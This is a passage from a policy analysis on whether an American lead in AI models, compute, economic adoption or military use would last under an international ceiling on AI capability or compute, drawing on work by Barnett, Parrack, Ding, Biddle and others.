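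Theft matters more under a ceiling than in a race. A stolen model soon goes out of date in a race, so the thief has to steal again or fall behind. Under a ceiling, the leader can't move on to a better model, so one successful theft could close the gap for as long as the agreement lasts. Under a freeze in place, the theft would break the agreement, but inspectors who looked only for training runs might miss it because copying a file requires no training.

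A lead in models therefore lasts only as long as the weights stay secure. Protecting them for a decade is much harder than protecting them for the few months before a better model replaces them.

### Research that needs few chips

The follower's own research does not diminish over time, so how long the lead lasts depends on whether an agreement can slow that research. A limit on compute might seem to slow it, since researchers need chips to test their ideas.

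Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 pretraining improvements used in Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, and estimated from the original papers how much compute each had taken to develop. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which proposed the limit of 10^24 FLOP on new models.

A limit of eight H100 chips would have ruled out only about half of these advances, as would a limit on total operations equal to what OpenAI used to train GPT-2, a model from 2019. The transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, came from experiments on a single machine with eight chips. The institute's draft agreement would let people keep up to 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so much of this research could have gone on without inspectors knowing.

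Barnett's estimates leave out the compute spent on failed experiments, which researchers rarely report, and on later tests of whether an idea also helps in very large models. Both omissions make the estimates too low. But researchers with little compute would probably have used it more carefully. The study also covers only pretraining, and much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning.

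Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the number of operations required grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year. If the trend continues, a typical innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP, and Barnett thinks limits on computation at that level might slow progress.

A method that works on a few chips may still provide little benefit at that scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP but four times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Under a low limit on training compute, neither country could get the full benefit of such a method, even if both knew about it.

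A ceiling on compute alone would therefore let both sides keep improving their models through better algorithms. If American researchers did this at least as fast as Chinese researchers did through their own work, Gan's condition would hold and America could stay ahead under the ceiling for years. A ceiling on capability would prevent this, because better algorithms would only reduce the compute that permitted models need, not make them more capable.

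### What is left when the models are equal

If China caught up and both countries used equally good models at the ceiling, America would still have more chips to run them on.

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an essay from the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) concludes that the US could probably run AI research below full speed without serious harm to its strategic position, provided it continued to use AI widely. Parrack reasons that the US leads by a few months in research and by several years in compute, and argues that the compute lead was always the more important one.

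Parrack puts the compute advantage at about nine to one. The Freedom Frequency essay puts it at about seven to one, and Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* at ten to one. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) puts the United States' share at 77 per cent and China's at 12 per cent, a ratio of a little over six. It adds that even American companies used only a fraction of their compute to train frontier models. Most of China's disadvantage is therefore in how widely it can use AI, how many approaches it can try and how much AI it can offer to other countries.

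If two sides have equal models, the one with nine times the compute can run roughly nine times as many AI workers. These could work in the economy or, if necessary, the armed forces. They would add the most if the capability ceiling is high, because less of the work would then be left to people.

The advantage in research is smaller. American compute is divided among several companies, so Parrack compares one leading American laboratory with one Chinese counterpart and finds a compute advantage of about 3.5 to one. Research speed grows more slowly than compute because many experiments must wait for earlier results. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research about 1.9 times faster. This is close to the square root of 3.5, and Gan also assumes a square-root relationship.

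A faster laboratory could give up part of its lead for safety and win it back later, or match a Chinese rival's speed with a fraction of its own compute. A strict capability ceiling would bar it from using the extra speed to build stronger models. It could still make existing models safer or cheaper to run, and it would have the speed in reserve if the ceiling rose or the agreement ended. The larger number of workers would be useful from the first day.

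### Would the compute advantage last?

Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute in a single project while the United States could not. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, takes this possibility seriously, arguing that national totals matter less than whether one Chinese laboratory can get enough chips to match the Americans. According to the paper, China has enough to match a training run on about 100,000 chips and might keep up as American companies move to clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. By 2030, however, a single frontier model might need millions of chips.

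Parrack's figures suggest that the United States could cope with pooling. The United States has 9 units of compute for every 1 in China. If China puts half its unit into research, it has 0.5 left to run models. The United States could match that research with 0.5 units and have 8.5 left, 17 times as much as China. If three competing American companies each matched it separately, 7.5 units would remain, still 15 times as much.

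Pooling is also less of a threat under a ceiling than in a race. It helps China train a stronger model, but the ceiling rules that out once China has caught up, and pooling does not give China any more chips to run the models it already has.

A more serious objection is that export controls might fail. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Nvidia's H200, which is well behind the best American chips, has about 32 per cent more processing power and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth than Huawei's best chip. Huawei expects its chips to improve more slowly than Nvidia's, so this gap should grow. But the article warns that current controls do not protect America's relative advantage in compute, because China could narrow it by buying enough American chips, even if they were never the newest.

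If China tripled its compute relative to America's, America's advantage in AI workers would fall from ninefold to threefold. Its advantage per laboratory would fall from 3.5 times to less than 1.2 times, and by the square-root rule American research would be only about 8 per cent faster than China's. A capability ceiling would give China years to do this without the risk of better American models appearing in the meantime.

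Parrack also asks what would happen if the United States misjudged the pace and China pulled ahead. The case for a recovery is that American laboratories would do research faster once the two sides were level, and that the United States could run far more AI even if it never regained the lead in models. Both arguments depend on export controls or something else that preserves the compute advantage, as does the answer to the objection about pooling.

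Two of Parrack's other arguments do not depend on export controls. A steadier pace might not set America back much, since failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. It would also give laboratories time to protect themselves against theft, which would help preserve the lead in models. Export controls may do little to protect that lead, since Barnett thinks China already has enough hardware for the kind of algorithmic research in the study.

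Even perfect export controls would not keep the ratio of AI workers at nine to one, because that ratio also depends on how much compute each worker needs. Abiri cites a fall in the price of running AI from $20 per million tokens (the fragments of words that a model reads and writes) in late 2022 to 7 cents just under two years later, or about ninefold every nine months. If China found ways to run its models with less compute and kept those methods secret, it could make up for a large shortage of chips. If the methods spread to America as quickly as American methods have spread to China, both countries would have more AI workers and the ratio would return to about nine to one.

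## Do the economic gains from a lead keep growing under a ceiling?

More AI workers should make a country richer, but whether they give it a lasting advantage depends on what happens to the other country's economy. AI might raise the leader's output by an amount the follower matches a few months later. Or it might make the leader's economy grow faster than the follower's every year, so the gap would keep widening even though neither side's models improved.

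### Three sizes of gap

In the mildest case, AI adds 1 point a year to output in both countries for ten years, so an economy that would have produced 100 produces 110. The follower's models are eight months behind, so its gains start eight months later. The gap in output reaches about 0.7 points, stays there for most of the decade and closes in the eight months after the leader's gains stop growing. Over the whole period, the lead gives the leader a one-time gain of about 7 per cent of one year's output.

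A lasting difference in growth rates keeps widening the gap. If the leader grows at 3 per cent a year and the follower at 2, the leader pulls ahead by about 10 per cent in ten years and by about a third in thirty.

Astral Codex Ten gives an extreme example when explaining what Plan A is meant to prevent. If the American economy grew by 150 per cent a year and China's by only 100 per cent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would rise by a factor of 2.5/2, or 1.25, every year. Over ten years, the ratio would rise by a factor of 1.25^10, or about 9.3, and an economy nine times larger "could easily crush its rival".

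The table assumes that the two economies start out equal.

| Leader's advantage | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gains, eight months earlier | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | 0.7 points | none |
| Growth of 3% against 2% | 1% | 5% | 10% | 16% |
| Growth of 150% against 100% | 25% | 3.1 times as large | 9.3 times as large | 28 times as large |

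A delay also loses more output when growth is fast. In an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, starting eight months earlier makes output a little over 1 per cent larger. According to *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on the forum LessWrong, the plan has American output growing by just over 80 per cent a year from 2033. At that rate, an eight-month head start makes the leader's economy 48 per cent larger. That percentage gap stays the same while both sides grow at the same rate. A head start alone can't produce the ninefold gap, which requires a lasting difference in growth rates.

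### When growth pays for more growth

Economists usually trace an economy's output to labour, capital (such as machines and buildings) and productivity, meaning how much it gets out of the other two. The White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the president's annual economic report, takes this approach to AI. A common textbook version is

Y = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

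where Y is output, A productivity, K capital and L labour. Suppose AI raises A by 10 per cent. Output rises by 10 per cent at once, and the extra income pays for more machines, which raise output further. But the number of workers hasn't changed, so each new machine adds less than the last. The process runs out when output is about 15 per cent higher, and the economy then grows at its old rate. A follower that adopts the same AI later gets the same 15 per cent.

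The result is very different if AI and robots can replace the workers. An economy can build chips and robots much faster than it can raise and train people, so the number of machines can keep growing. Growth then depends mainly on how much of its output the country reinvests in making more of them.

Suppose a dollar's worth of chips and robots produces $2 of output a year, and a fifth of the machines wear out each year. For every dollar's worth of machines it has, a country that reinvests 60 per cent of its output adds $1.20 and loses 20 cents, so its stock doubles. A country that reinvests 85 per cent adds $1.70 and loses 20 cents, so its stock grows by 150 per cent. These are the two growth rates in the Astral Codex Ten example, and two countries with exactly the same AI could have them.

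In the explosive case, the leader could therefore lose its lead. If the leader started with twice as many machines, but the follower reinvested more and grew at 150 per cent a year against the leader's 100, the follower would catch up in just over three years. Even a ninefold head start, near the top of estimates of America's compute advantage, would disappear in ten years.

The White House chapter leaves AI able to perform all human tasks out of its analysis, though it cites the economist Robin Hanson's finding that such AI would cause explosive growth. According to an essay in the policy journal American Affairs, the first country to automate most human labour might secure "indefinite economic and technological supremacy". The essay also raises the question of how anyone would profit from intelligence once it became a cheap commodity.

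A ceiling near today's models would leave people doing much of the work, so the textbook case is more likely to apply. The explosive case requires capable robots and a ceiling about as high as Plan A's.

Real economies would also reinvest more slowly than the example suggests. *GATE* (2025), a growth model from Epoch AI, includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. A new data centre in Northern Virginia, for example, can already wait up to seven years to connect to the electricity grid.

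### The case that compute compounds

That waiting time comes from *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper that gives one of the fullest arguments for lasting gains. The paper is about how democracies should build data centres, not about a treaty, but much of it would apply under a ceiling.

A Carnegie Endowment paper argues that countries that don't use AI on a large scale risk seeing their output, institutions and influence weaken relative to countries that do. Companies with plenty of compute nearby can use AI in everything from drug discovery to logistics. Data centres may also attract researchers and engineers, whose breakthroughs justify building more data centres. The paper calls this a "virtuous cycle" and expects economic and military power to depend increasingly on AI capability.

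The United States has a large head start in such a cycle. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or about 2 per cent of US GDP. China probably made no more than 4 per cent as many AI chips as the United States in 2025, but it generates nearly two and a half times as much electricity. China is therefore mainly short of chips, while the United States is mainly short of power.

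A ceiling would weaken part of the cycle. Researchers could still find new drugs and materials, but they could not turn their breakthroughs into more capable models. The ceiling would also make other countries less dependent on American companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a model in a foreign data centre soon falls behind without updates from its provider. If the best permitted model stayed the same for years, a country with a copy would need far fewer updates.

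The argument about large-scale AI use would hold under a ceiling, since a country with more chips could still provide AI to more of its companies.

The paper's own financial model provides less evidence of compounding. In the model, opening a 100-megawatt American data centre a year late costs its owner more than $500 million, a little over 5 per cent of the project's lifetime value. This looks more like the first case than the third, because the owner loses a fixed sum and doesn't fall further behind each year. The whole economy could lose more than the owner if the delay also held up companies that would have used the data centre.

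### Plan A's economic zones

Plan A is designed for the possibility that growth becomes explosive. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s in the plan's scenario. The AI Futures Project's economic model projects that world output will grow about 200-fold during that decade. A country could then obey every limit on its models and still outbuild its rival, which might restart the arms race the deal was supposed to end.

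The plan would treat factories much as it treats data centres. According to Astral Codex Ten, the United States, China and the other participating countries would restrict AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all of them would monitor. The monitoring is also meant to stop anyone from using new medical technology to make biological weapons.

According to figures quoted in the LessWrong review, the plan would limit growth in the production of robots and compute to fourfold a year. In 2032 the American limit would be 80 million robots, about one for every four Americans, and as much computing power as 5 billion H100 chips. Companies would trade permits at around $200,000 per robot. The reviewer thinks that price is too low, given the fast economic growth forecast in the plan.

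Whether the zones would reduce a lead depends on how negotiators divided the total. If each country started from what it already had and both limits grew at the same rate, the ratio between them would stay the same, as the capability gap does in a freeze in place. If both countries eventually had the same limit, the follower could catch up, as it can under a common ceiling. A shared growth limit wouldn't help a country that couldn't build fast enough to reach it. If one side quadrupled its robots every year and the other only tripled them, the ratio of the first side's robots to the second's would grow more than fourfold in five years.

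The reviewer expects the division to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, because no split is obviously fair. Limits in proportion to population would reduce China's lead in robots, while the United States would object to limits based on existing numbers because they would preserve that lead. For chips, existing numbers would favour the United States, so the two countries could conceivably trade one advantage for the other.

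A quota on robots would also need a definition of a robot. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, admits that robots have no natural performance measure to limit, whereas inspectors can compare chips by how many operations they perform. A country might keep to its quota by building fewer but better robots.

Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, calls its economic model "relatively scrappy" and says none of the team are economists. He also says mainstream economists expect growth to continue at about 3 per cent a year. The LessWrong reviewer guesses a rate in between, 30 to 60 per cent a year, under weaker restrictions than the plan proposes. If the mainstream view is right, there will be no explosive growth for the zones to contain.

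### Being first or using it everywhere

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding has studied how earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computers, changed the balance between great powers. These technologies have uses in almost every part of an economy and keep improving for decades.

Ding (2024), in *The Rise and Fall of Technological Leadership* and in a book the same year, argues that how widely a country uses a new technology matters more than being first in a few industries. A country needs institutions that spread the technology through the whole economy, and especially a large supply of ordinary engineers who can put it to work. He argues against the view that a country becomes dominant through "a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors", in the words of Daniel Drezner, quoted in the Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony*. On that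 view, the country enters a few fast-growing industries first and collects most of the profits.

One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States between about 1870 and 1914. The United States overtook Britain as the most productive economy, even though Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and much of the rest of the chemical industry, one of the most advanced industries of the time. This suggests that being first in a new industry did not decide which country gained the most. He gives much of the credit to machine tools, which American manufacturers used to make interchangeable parts for products as different as sewing machines and bicycles. Britain had pioneered many of these tools, but America trained more mechanical engineers to use them and did more to standardise parts.

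If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in models will matter much less than a few years' lead in adoption. Suppose America and China have identical models from the first day, and AI can eventually add 10 points to output in either country. America takes ten years to get the full gain and China takes twenty. The gap between them peaks at 5 points, seven times what an eight-month lag in models would produce, and doesn't close until year twenty.

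The theory does not establish which country that favours. Ding thinks the United States is better placed than China to adopt AI widely, because more of its universities train people to apply it.

Other scholars responded to the book in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which includes Drezner's review, "An Apolitical Theory of Great-Power Transitions". Politics matters here because export controls and the treaty itself could affect how much AI each country can use.

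There are also only a few industrial revolutions to learn from, and AI may be an exception. Unlike a machine tool, AI can be downloaded and might help its owner reorganise the factory. If AI can do much of the work of installing itself, ordinary engineers may matter less and adoption may take years instead of decades. That would shorten the period in which one side was ahead, unless the faster side also had the explosive growth described earlier.

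### How fast institutions can change

Computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* in 2025, using the example of electricity, which did little for factory productivity for nearly forty years after the first central power station. Owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor, and the big gains came when they redesigned their factories around production lines. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the use of AI to lag decades behind its invention in fields where mistakes can kill people.

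In November 2026, after much faster progress in AI, they developed the idea with another researcher in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect models to keep improving quickly and call AI transformative, but they think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects more than the models' abilities will.

Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to establish that a drug is safe. A country whose AI found a drug eight months earlier might gain nothing if its trials took a year longer. They criticise people who stop the analysis there, and want to know whether computer simulations could replace some tests and how regulators would have to change to allow it.

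Under a ceiling, reforms like these might be worth more than the lead in models. Neither country would yet be using its AI well, and the one that changed its rules and workplaces faster could gain for years. Other countries can copy a successful reform, just as they can copy a model, but they may have to overcome opposition from professions and companies that benefit from the old rules.

The argument is weaker for a very high ceiling. A new company staffed almost entirely by AI would have no old habits to change, and it could take customers from companies that had them. It would still need permits, electricity and, if it made drugs, approval to sell them, so institutions would continue to matter, but mainly through governments.

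### What the evidence fits so far

Most figures for AI's effect on growth are forecasts. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of how much AI could add to annual growth, including 1.5 percentage points from Goldman Sachs and 2.8 from the economists Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek. Both forecasts date from 2023, but Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* finds several later ones comparable to the Goldman Sachs figure. It also describes an extreme scenario in which AI makes GDP 32 per cent higher by 2030.

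These forecasts estimate how much AI might add to one economy, not the gap between two. If both countries get the same gain but one gets it eight months later, the gap peaks at 1 percentage point on the Goldman Sachs figure and just under 2 points on the higher one. If the 32 per cent arrived evenly over four years, the gap would reach about 5 points.

The figures for actual use are patchy. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the advantage is passing from whoever builds the best model to whoever uses AI best, and that China is doing well at this. Graylin, a technology executive who has worked in China for decades and wants narrower export controls, gives these figures:

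- More than 100 million people a day use Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese company ByteDance. That is about 7 per cent of China's population.
- People have downloaded the Qwen models from Alibaba, another Chinese company, more than 700 million times and made over 180,000 modified versions.
- China accounts for 54 per cent of the world's new industrial robots.

This shows that Chinese AI is popular, but not that it has made Chinese workers more productive. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, and one developer may download a model many times. Many industrial robots also follow fixed instructions and need no advanced AI.

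Graylin cites a steep fall in US job openings since 2022 and Stanford research that links the fall to the automation of junior jobs in software and customer service. If the research is right, some American companies already use AI to do work people used to do. But interest rates also rose sharply from 2022, which would have reduced hiring anyway.

The United States may have more to gain overall. According to World Bank data cited by Graylin, AI could affect over 60 per cent of American jobs and about 40 per cent of Chinese ones. If it made the workers in those jobs 10 per cent more productive, output would rise by about 6 per cent in America and 4 per cent in China, assuming that all jobs contribute equally. The difference of 2 percentage points would last but not keep growing.

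China's government is trying to speed up AI adoption. Its AI Plus programme aims to use AI to drive growth as the workforce shrinks, according to Trivium China's *The AI Plus initiative*. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, contrasts this with Washington's view of AI as a race to win. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that the methods China used to spread earlier technologies suit AI poorly. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by nearly half in early 2025, and the second quarter's total of $4.7 billion was the lowest in a decade. The Carnegie paper attributes the decline partly to Beijing's record of cracking down on innovative companies.

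Some of the best evidence on the value of a small gap comes from American companies that use Chinese models. Cursor, which makes a popular coding tool, presented a model as its own work, but the model turned out to be an adapted version of the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. Graylin reports that the Chinese models released around the Lunar New Year in 2026 were within a few per cent of the American frontier at about a tenth of the price. In April 2026, four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, were Chinese.

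OpenRouter's users are mostly developers who compare prices, so they don't represent all businesses, and many companies still pay much more for the best American models. But Cursor built on a model from the follower even though it competes in one of the fields where better AI matters most. Its choice also shows that the gains from a model don't stay in the country that made it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* acknowledges that countries with frontier companies should find it easier to commercialise AI, but does not treat building frontier models as the only path to growth.

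The evidence fits the first case best. A lead of a few months in models like today's seems likely to give the United States a gain of perhaps one or two percent of output, which would shrink as China caught up. Lasting differences in adoption could produce something like the second case for a decade or more. At present those differences might favour either country, and they would not depend much on who had the better model when the freeze began.

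Nothing so far resembles the third case, but today's growth figures are weak evidence about an economy where AI and robots can do nearly all the work. An early sign of the third case would be factories and data centres that AI and robots could build and run with very few people. If these appeared in one country first, the other country would have little time to respond, because the gap would double about every three years at the growth rates in the Astral Codex Ten example.

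## Would a lead below the ceiling change the military balance?

An extra one or two per cent of output would buy more weapons, but people who worry about an AI lead in war are usually thinking of direct military uses of AI. An army with the better model might plan better, find targets faster, fly drones without pilots and invent new weapons sooner. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that an AI lead would put China in a position to "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

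Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, quotes the remark and objects that it leaves out most of the steps between having a better model and winning a battle, including finding the minerals, building the factories, training the engineers and getting the drones to the war. Bauschard suggests looking at what the lead would let one side do to the other.

### From a better model to a military result

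OpenAI published a paper on these steps in February 2026. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, draw on interviews with retired generals, former officials and heads of weapons laboratories, and describe three pathways by which AI could affect relations between countries:

- It could change what force a country can use, and so what it can deter.
- It could change which resources make a country powerful. Compute might become one of them.
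- It could change how well a country understands its rivals and how long it can keep its own secrets.

Most direct military uses belong to the first pathway. They differ in whether the leader gets a benefit once or can build on it.

Better AI mostly brings a one-time gain in planning and logistics. A better model might let an army supply the same troops with 90 trucks instead of 100 on every operation, but that saving doesn't grow. The follower makes the same saving once its own model is good enough.

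Pruet and colleagues describe an exception, in which a small difference in ability could have a large effect. Some military moves look attractive at first but turn out badly several steps later. An AI that can look five steps ahead could set such a trap for one that can look only four. A freeze in place would preserve that difference.

Extra compute might also help a planner look further ahead. If each move has three plausible replies, looking one step further takes three times as much work, so a side with nine times the compute could look two steps further with the same model. With ten plausible replies, it would gain slightly less than one step. Real wars are much less predictable than this, and a forecast five steps ahead may be of little use.

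Better targeting tends to lose value with use, so a lead in it is worth most at the start of a war. AI can search drone and satellite pictures for vehicles faster than people can, but the enemy learns what the AI can detect and starts to hide, spread out and jam signals. Stephen Biddle, a Columbia University professor who studies how armies fight, gives an example in Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023). The United States sent Ukraine guided HIMARS rockets in June 2022. A little over a year later, Russian forces were routinely jamming the rockets' GPS signals, which made them far less accurate.

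Autonomous weapons need both software and factories. An army can quickly copy better software onto all its drones, but it has to manufacture each drone. The software must also run on a chip small enough to fly. The Army War College's *Constraint Breeds Lethality* reports that Russia has used smuggled Western parts, including small Nvidia computers called Jetson modules, for autonomous targeting. Russia is far behind the AI frontier, so autonomous targeting doesn't require a lead in the huge models that run in data centres. Growth in drone production could lead to further growth only if the ceiling were high enough for robots to build more robots.

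Weapons research has the best chance of building on itself, because one discovery can provide tools for the next.

### A century of research in ten years

Pruet and colleagues illustrate this with submarines. Suppose AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold by 2030. The ten years to 2040 would then bring a century of progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years beyond the point it would otherwise have reached by that submarine's retirement.

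Magnetic sensing is one way to improve submarine detection. A submarine's metal hull slightly disturbs the magnetic field around it, and superconducting sensors can pick up very small disturbances. Materials that superconduct at higher temperatures would make these sensors easier to use at sea. AI has begun to show promise in the search for such materials, though the paper reports no confirmed breakthrough.

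How far ahead the leader would get depends on how much AI speeds up the research. If the better AI makes research s times as fast, and the leader has it t months before the follower, the leader gains

(s − 1) × t

months of ordinary progress. Once the follower has equally good AI, both sides advance at the same speed and the gap stops growing.

| Speed of weapons research with the better AI | Gain from an 8-month lead | Gain from a 24-month lead |
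|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | about 2 months | about 5 months |
| Twice as fast | 8 months | 2 years |
| Ten times as fast | 6 years | 18 years |

The calculation overstates the leader's gain because it leaves out any help the follower would get from AI before catching up. It also covers only research, and the leader would still have to build the sensors and spread them across an ocean.

Freezing each side's AI at its current level would let the gap in research keep growing. If AI let the leader do research at 1.5 times the old pace and the follower at 1.4 times, the leader would gain a tenth of a year of research, measured at the old pace, every year, or one year per decade. A lead in compute could have the same effect even if the models were equal. Pruet and colleagues ask whether ten times the compute would let a country make discoveries at a decisively faster pace, and leave the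 question open.

Nobody knows which row of the table is realistic. The paper quotes Kapoor and Narayanan's warning that AI might slow science by making flawed theories more useful. It also quotes Microsoft's chief executive, who wants to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials science into 25, the same tenfold speed-up as in the submarine example.

### The case that a short lead is enough

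In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a section of his widely read 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner compared an AI lead to the American-led coalition's advantage in the Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991 and roughly matched the coalition in numbers, but the ground war lasted only 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

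Aschenbrenner attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology, including guided bombs, early stealth aircraft and better sensors. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, because superintelligence might fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. Similarly, in the table, a two-year lead at ten times the normal speed amounts to 18 years of progress.

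A ceiling that prevents superintelligence would also prevent the speedup that turns a two-year lead into a twenty-year one. If AI only doubles the speed of research, a two-year lead in AI puts a country about two years ahead in weapons, and an army with the weapons of 1991 would not have crushed one with the weapons of 1989. Aschenbrenner also thinks a lead of only months could be decisive during an intelligence explosion, which a ceiling is meant to prevent. His argument still has some force if the ceiling is at the level of top human experts, because AI that good could do much of a weapons laboratory's work.

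Anthropic's *2028* (2026) covers a nearer future. The company, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation could give the United States and its allies a lead of 12 to 24 months, and that such a lead by 2028 would be "enormously advantageous". It expects a country to be able to field new targeting or drone-swarm capabilities in weeks rather than years. It also expects better AI to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, which would widen the lead in other military technologies.

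A freeze signed today would preserve a much smaller lead than the 12 to 24 months Anthropic describes. Anthropic estimated the current lead as "at least several months", and the longer lead depends on American models continuing to improve. In its favourable scenario, the United States releases much stronger models in 2028 that China can't match until 2029 or 2030. A ceiling near today's level would rule out those models.

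The argument about fast fielding is stronger. If the leader's AI could coordinate a drone swarm at the time of the freeze and the follower's couldn't, the leader could field that ability within weeks. It would keep the advantage until the follower caught up, or for as long as a freeze in place lasted. But Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster, and says the Chinese army already buys DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles.

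### What decided the Gulf War

In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) disputed the usual explanation of the Gulf War long before Aschenbrenner used it. He wanted to explain why the coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the 1967 Six-Day War.

Advanced technology alone doesn't explain the one-sided outcome of the 1991 Gulf War. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, and many of their crews fought back. The US Marines had mostly 1960s tanks without the Army's thermal sights or modern armour, yet they lost fewer tanks than the Army.

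Biddle argues that new technology was devastating because Iraqi troops made mistakes that exposed them to it. *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* (Biddle, 1997) reports that in one battle, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than 11 hits in total at point-blank range. Even so, they destroyed four of the best American tanks.

Biddle tested the idea with a detailed computer simulation of another battle, 73 Easting. When he gave the Americans older weapons and kept the Iraqi mistakes, American losses rose about tenfold, so technology mattered a great deal. But he argues that without those mistakes, the coalition would have suffered heavy losses despite its technology.

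The Gulf War is therefore a poor guide to a war between the United States and China, unless one of them turns out to be as unskilled as Iraq. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so its army's skill is hard to judge. AI might supply some of the missing skill, for example by training gunners or pointing out badly placed defences. If two armies had nearly equal models, the less skilled one might gain more from this help.

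### How quickly an army can use a model

Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on "the assimilation process", not on the technology. He compared an army that can't absorb AI to someone with a feast in front of them whose jaw is wired shut.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues in a 2010 book that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much money and organisational change it requires, according to Strategic Studies Quarterly. In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), he compared AI to electricity and the combustion engine rather than to any single weapon. In *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, he expects AI's many uses to limit the advantage of being first in most areas. He also warns that using AI well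 may require a great deal of reorganisation.

A slow organisation can easily waste a lead in models. Suppose the leader gets a new model six months before the follower but needs twelve months to put it into service, while the follower needs only three. The follower's troops then get the new capability three months before the leader's.

A strategy the Pentagon released in January 2026 requires it to adopt new frontier models within 30 days of their release but leaves the details for later, according to War on the Rocks. The article warns that, without more trained people and better infrastructure, adoption will stay confined to a few offices.

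Whether a military adopts AI successfully can depend on its leaders. Drew Cukor writes in Fortune (2026) that Project Maven, the Pentagon's programme for using AI to analyse drone video, succeeded because senior leaders fought for it and replaced old ways of working, not because its technology was different.

A capability ceiling would probably do little to disrupt the Chinese army's approach to AI, which doesn't depend on the next big model. Researchers at Georgetown University describe the army as "not waiting for AI breakthroughs", according to Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure*. The army is betting on many small gains instead, and subsidies encourage Chinese companies to adapt civilian products for military use.

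Compute can also be unavailable when an army needs it. Most American AI chips belong to private companies. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring how long a government would take to redirect such chips in an emergency. If the United States took months and China took days, a ninefold American advantage in chips might not help in a short war.

A major war would probably speed up adoption. In *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Steckler (2026) lists entrenched culture, slow bureaucracy and a weakened industrial base among the peacetime obstacles, and expects an all-out war against an equal opponent to remove most of them. The better model could then give a larger advantage, if the war lasted long enough for the military to change.

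### Why weapons are harder to copy than models

Some military leads last for decades. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) contrasts two attempts to copy a rival's weapons. Before the First World War, Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's new *Dreadnought*. A century later, China was struggling to match American jet fighters, despite modern communications and cyber espionage.

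They attribute the difference to complexity. A modern fighter has so many interacting parts that a tiny fault in one can ruin the whole aircraft, and stolen plans don't show engineers how to find such faults. In War on the Rocks, they give the example of software with 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines, which adds up to nearly 30,000 defects in five million lines.

If AI helped American engineers design a new aircraft six months sooner, China might need many years to copy it. A short lead in AI could therefore become a long lead in a particular weapon, which is a serious argument for a lasting advantage. But most of the delay would come from American experience in building aircraft, which the United States would have without any lead in AI.

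The models themselves are much easier to copy. In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that technological leads fade as the technology spreads, but they accept stealth aircraft and the most advanced chipmaking machines as exceptions. Leads in those two technologies depend much more on factories and on skills that engineers learn by practice than a lead in AI models does.

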